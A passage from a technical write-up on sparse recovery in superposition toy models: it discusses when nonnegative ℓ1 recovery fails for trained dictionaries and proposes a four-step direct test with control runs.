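A limit of exactly 1, as in the networks of width 50 that minimised squared error, means that the worst feature's column lies in the convex hull of the origin and the other columns, so it is not a vertex of the polytope. Nonnegative ℓ1 recovery then fails to identify that feature even when it is the only one active. At larger widths the limit is slightly above 1, so recovery identifies the worst feature when it is active alone, but not in every input with two active features. Borobia and colleagues trace the problem to a few columns that are much shorter than the rest.

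This failure may not carry over to the toy model, although the toy model also minimises squared error. The networks of Borobia and colleagues differ from it by applying a ReLU inside the narrow layer and learning a separate readout matrix. In the large toy models of Guo and colleagues, the represented features all have nearly the same length.

Training on the fourth power of the error produced dictionaries that were better than random ones at every width. The advantage shrank from 42% at width 50 to 18% at width 400, so by this measure the wider trained dictionaries were more like random ones. But every network had the same number of training steps, and the largest may have needed more. The measure also applies to linear readouts and worst-case inputs, whereas the recovery curve applies to ℓ1 recovery and typical inputs.

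*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds a guarantee into the dictionary by restricting the decoder matrix. Under its theorem's assumptions, every set of up to 2k columns is linearly independent, which rules out identical and opposite columns. This guarantees that exhaustive search can recover a k-sparse code, but it does not determine where ℓ1 recovery starts to fail.

### How to test a trained dictionary directly

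Lengths, overlaps and leverages are indirect evidence. A direct test would run ℓ1 recovery on a trained W and compare its success rate with the curve. One could take a toy model with 10,000 features and a width of 350, just wide enough to represent them all in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The test would have four steps:

1. Remove any columns with lengths near zero and recalculate δ.
2. Choose k of the remaining features at random, give them any positive values and compute the hidden vector h = Wx.
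3. Find the nonnegative vector with the smallest sum that gives the same h, and check whether it equals x.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times for each k and find where the success rate crosses 50%.

If all 10,000 features remain, the Gaussian threshold from the recovery curve is about 59 active features. The transition for a Gaussian matrix of this size should be only a few features wide, so the test could detect a shift of one or two features.

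Two control runs would help explain any difference. Scaling all columns to the same length would show whether short columns are responsible. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen columns would show whether the result depends on the signs of the overlaps, which can matter for nonnegative inputs.

The matrix P could then show which columns are responsible. For a Gaussian matrix of this size, the off-diagonal entries of P would typically be about 0.002, and the largest would be about 0.01. An opposite pair would stand out with an entry of about −0.035.
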